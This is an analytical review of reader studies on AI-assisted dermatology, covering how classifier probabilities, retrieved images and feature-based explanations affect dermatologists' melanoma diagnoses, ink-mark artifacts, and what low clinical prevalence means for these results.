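Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, trained a network to sort pictures into seven diagnoses, three of them malignant. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Each test had 28 pictures, four for each diagnosis. Participants diagnosed every picture alone, then again with one of four kinds of help:

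- the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the network's probability that the growth was malignant
- similar pictures with known diagnoses
- the share of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis

Showing doctors the classifier's seven probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, and showing them earlier readers' choices also helped. Showing them the malignancy probability or similar pictures did not improve their accuracy.

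Both kinds of probability are direct scores, so how useful a score is depends on the question the doctor needs to answer. A doctor can't tell from an 84% probability of malignancy which of the three malignant diagnoses is right, but Tschandl and colleagues point out that it may help with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

The similar pictures may have failed because of how the program chose them. It always showed the four closest pictures for each diagnosis, so readers had 28 pictures to compare and couldn't tell which diagnosis was more likely by counting them. Readers spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the pictures, compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and looked at fewer of the pictures as the test went on. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (2023), similar pictures raised the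 average accuracy of nine readers from 62.2% to 84.9%. The most common diagnosis among the six pictures retrieved in that study was right 89% of the time. Readers who chose it would have done very well, so the pictures may have helped in the same way a score does.

Tschandl and colleagues' network recognised 77.7% of cases, averaged over the seven diagnoses. A reader who always accepted its top diagnosis should therefore have done about as well as the readers who saw its probabilities. Experts gained 13.4 points when they were unsure of their own diagnosis and nothing when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues measured confidence by how long the experts took to answer.

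In a further experiment with 155 people, whenever the network gave the correct diagnosis the highest probability, the researchers swapped the numbers so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest instead. With the unaltered probabilities, accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points. With the altered ones, it fell by a median of 6.3 points, and readers at every level of experience did worse. Nobody saw features or a heatmap along with the altered numbers, so the experiment can't show whether visible evidence would have helped readers notice the mistakes.

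### Named features marked on the picture

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that predicts features dermatologists use, such as white lines or black dots at the edge of the lesion. Fourteen dermatologists labelled these features in 3,611 pictures, and the researchers trained the classifier on 2,646 of those pictures. The classifier diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, and a nevus otherwise. Its explanation names the features it detected and outlines the regions that most influenced their detection.

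This explanation is part-based, and the program actually computes its label from the parts, but the explanation may leave some out. According to the paper's methods, the program showed only features with a confidence above 0.7, or the most confident one if none reached that level. A doctor could therefore see only one feature cited for a melanoma diagnosis that required two.

The study had three phases, at least two weeks apart. The participants, nearly all dermatologists, first diagnosed 15 pictures without the AI. They then saw the same pictures with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. In the last two phases, they also knew how often the AI was generally right about melanomas and nevi.

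Average accuracy, with melanomas and nevi weighted equally, was 66.2% without AI. The table gives the results for the 116 people who completed the other two phases. The confidence and trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, combine the published averages for cases where the classifier was certain and cases where it was uncertain.

| Measure | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
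| Accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone significantly improved the doctors' accuracy. Adding the explanation didn't improve it further, but did significantly increase their confidence and trust. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12.25% and 17.52%, but the average ratings in the table rose by only about 3.5% each. They probably averaged the percentage changes of individual ratings, which exaggerates increases. If trust goes from 4 to 8 for one picture and from 8 to 4 for another, the average rating is unchanged, but the average percentage change is +25%.

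The increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 11. The result is too uncertain to establish over-reliance, but it gives no reason to think the explanations helped doctors catch errors.

The program also described its evidence as strong or weak. This made no difference to trust, which averaged 6.95 for strong evidence and 6.96 for weak, but doctors were slightly more confident in their own diagnoses when the evidence was strong.

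Citing features is difficult partly because dermatologists often disagree about them. Chanda and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where two lists of two features with one in common would score 0.5. Agreement averaged 0.27 between the AI and clinicians and 0.28 between two clinicians. The AI therefore agreed with clinicians about as little as they agreed with each other, which is a more accurate description than the paper's claim of strong alignment.

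For nevi, the AI's most common explanation was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that resembles a melanoma. Many participants disagreed with it. It also gives a doctor little to check, because it includes no reason why the lesion isn't a melanoma.

### Ink marks, rulers and sun-damaged skin

Surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before removing it, and some photographs include a ruler. If ink and rulers are more common in pictures of melanomas, a network may learn to treat them as evidence of cancer. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested this for ink with a commercial classifier approved for medical use in Europe. They photographed 130 lesions before and after marking the skin around them, then cropped the marks out of the pictures. The counts in the table are calculated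 from the published percentages.

| Photograph | Melanomas recognised | Nevi recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 90 of 107 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 | 49 of 107 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 104 of 107 |

The ink increased the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The lesions were the same, so this is much stronger evidence of the ink's effect than a heatmap could provide. Cropping left 3 false alarms, fewer than in the unmarked pictures, so something else in the surroundings may also have raised the scores, or the classifier may do better when the lesion fills more of the picture.

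The ink changed the size of the scores more than their ranking. A randomly chosen melanoma scored higher than a randomly chosen nevus 96.9% of the time without marks and 92.2% of the time with them. But with the marks, many nevi scored so high that the classifier labeled them melanomas. A doctor who saw only a high melanoma score could not tell that ink had raised it.

A list of features probably wouldn't reveal this either. The list Chanda and colleagues used has no entry for ink or rulers, so their program can't report them. It does include an off-centre "structureless area" of almost any colour, and a patch of violet ink might trigger that. The explanation would then cite a melanoma feature that the mole doesn't have. An outline on the picture is more likely to expose the error, because a doctor could see that it surrounds ink. But if the outline contains both ink and a suspicious part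 of the mole, the doctor can't tell which one affected the classifier's output. Chanda and colleagues describe the same problem for heatmaps.

Their classifier may be less vulnerable to ink because they trained it to focus on the regions dermatologists had marked. In its heatmaps, the average value inside the lesion was 35.9 times the average outside, compared with 4.1 times for an ordinary network. They conclude that the ordinary network learned false associations more often, but high heatmap values outside the lesion don't prove that an association is false. A better test would compare the classifier's output on photographs of the same moles with and without ink.

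The surrounding skin can also be good evidence. Tschandl and colleagues found that their network gave more weight to the background when it predicted actinic keratosis, a growth caused by long-term sun damage. The skin around such a growth is always sun-damaged, so the background seemed to be a valid clue. After the researchers taught this clue to 189 medical students, the students correctly diagnosed 47.3% of these growths, up from 32.5%.

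Chanda and colleagues, by contrast, consider the surrounding skin uninformative for telling melanomas from nevi. Both views can be right, because the classifiers answer different questions. But cropping every picture to remove ink could remove useful evidence. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) mentions the lack of surrounding skin in its pictures as a limitation, because sun damage and other pigmented spots were hard to assess without it.

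### Newer reader studies

The most relevant recent study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), is a follow-up to the 2024 one. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 pictures with the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same pictures with both the AI's diagnosis and an explanation. A webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes.

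This time accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is less than half an extra correct picture per dermatologist. Thirty-four people improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The researchers suggest that accuracy rose because the newer classifier was more accurate and participants had fewer other tasks. They also showed only the most confident explanation, which was more likely to be correct and less confusing than a long list.

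The explanation always came second, so some of the gain could come from practice or from paying more attention the second time. The researchers cite evidence that doctors seldom remember medical images, but that evidence is from radiology, and people can get better at a task without remembering particular images. A group that saw the diagnosis twice without an explanation would have shown how much repetition alone improves results.

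The newer explanations may also be less faithful. To train on pictures without feature labels, the researchers gave the network one output for the diagnosis and another for the features. The two outputs share most of the network, but the program no longer computes the diagnosis from the features. Ink could therefore raise the melanoma output while the explanation correctly names a feature of the mole that contributed little. The newer explanations improved accuracy, while those in the 2024 study, which were closer to the program's rule, did not. However, the studies differ in too many ways to attribute that result to faithfulness.

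Both studies used a bare diagnosis as the baseline, with no probability for the individual picture, so neither compares a score with features. Tschandl and colleagues tested probabilities but not named features. Their 13-point gain is not comparable to the 2.8 points here, because their readers started without any AI help and chose among seven diagnoses, while these dermatologists already had the AI's answer and chose between two.

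Some newer systems show scores and features together. *MelanomaNet* (2025) uses the ABCDE criteria, a standard checklist of asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution (change over time). In one example, the network diagnosed melanoma with 100% confidence, while a separate measure flagged the prediction as uncertain. Large diameter supported the diagnosis, but the scores for asymmetry, irregular border and multiple colours all counted against it. In another example, large diameter supported a diagnosis of nevus, although the checklist treats it as a warning sign for melanoma. These two examples don't show whether doctors would notice such conflicts and look more carefully, or just follow the 100% confidence score.

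Other studies have collected opinions about feature-based explanations. In *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), three dermatologists rated written reports and said the reports could increase trust. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024) is a meta-analysis of reader studies that measured diagnostic accuracy, which is a better test than opinion. *SketchXplain* (2026) draws the checklist features as sketches for people who aren't specialists. Its designers ran a qualitative study but not a timed test, because people would need considerable training to use the features. Part-based explanations in medicine generally have this limitation, since a patient who can recognise an arm may not know what an irregular border looks like.

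### From the test to the clinic

Reader studies can show how trained people respond to an explanation under controlled conditions, but their results may not carry over to routine practice, where melanomas are much rarer. Half the pictures in both studies by Chanda and colleagues were melanomas. Suppose a doctor with AI support recognises 80% of melanomas and 80% of nevi. With equal numbers of each, 80% of the doctor's melanoma diagnoses are right. If only 20 lesions in 1,000 are melanomas and the rest are nevi, the doctor recognises 16 melanomas but also mistakes 196 nevi for melanomas, so fewer than 8% of the melanoma diagnoses are right.

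A calibrated score has the same problem. About 22% of the lesions in the 2025 classifier's data were melanomas. If the score is well calibrated for such data, a melanoma score of 0.70 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 8.3. When 2% of lesions are melanomas, the same evidence gives a probability of only 0.14. An explanation based on features would need a similar correction, because a suspicious feature is also weaker evidence of melanoma when melanoma is rare.

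Both studies used only lesions that a doctor had found suspicious enough to biopsy, and participants knew nothing about the patient. Tschandl and colleagues came closer to practice in an experiment with 11 physicians, who reconsidered cases they had managed in person. This time they saw the network's probabilities and the patient's age, sex and lesion location, but weren't told that the patients were their own. For 7 of 45 benign lesions, they switched from removal to monitoring, without a corresponding increase in malignant lesions left in place. But they made the first decision with the patient in front of them and the second on a screen, so the probabilities may not explain all of the change.

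Even studies of new patients don't always test how doctors use a classifier's output. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024) compared a classifier with dermatologists at several German centres but didn't test whether the classifier changed their treatment decisions. A trial could test this by randomly assigning patients to doctors who see a calibrated score, named features or both, then counting missed melanomas and unnecessary removals.

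Such a trial should also measure time. In the 2025 study, dermatologists' eyes paused on more points when they had an explanation, even when they agreed with the AI (16.7 pauses compared with 14.2). The extra effort is small for 16 pictures, but a doctor examining dozens of moles on one patient may stop reading the explanations and look only at the diagnosis.
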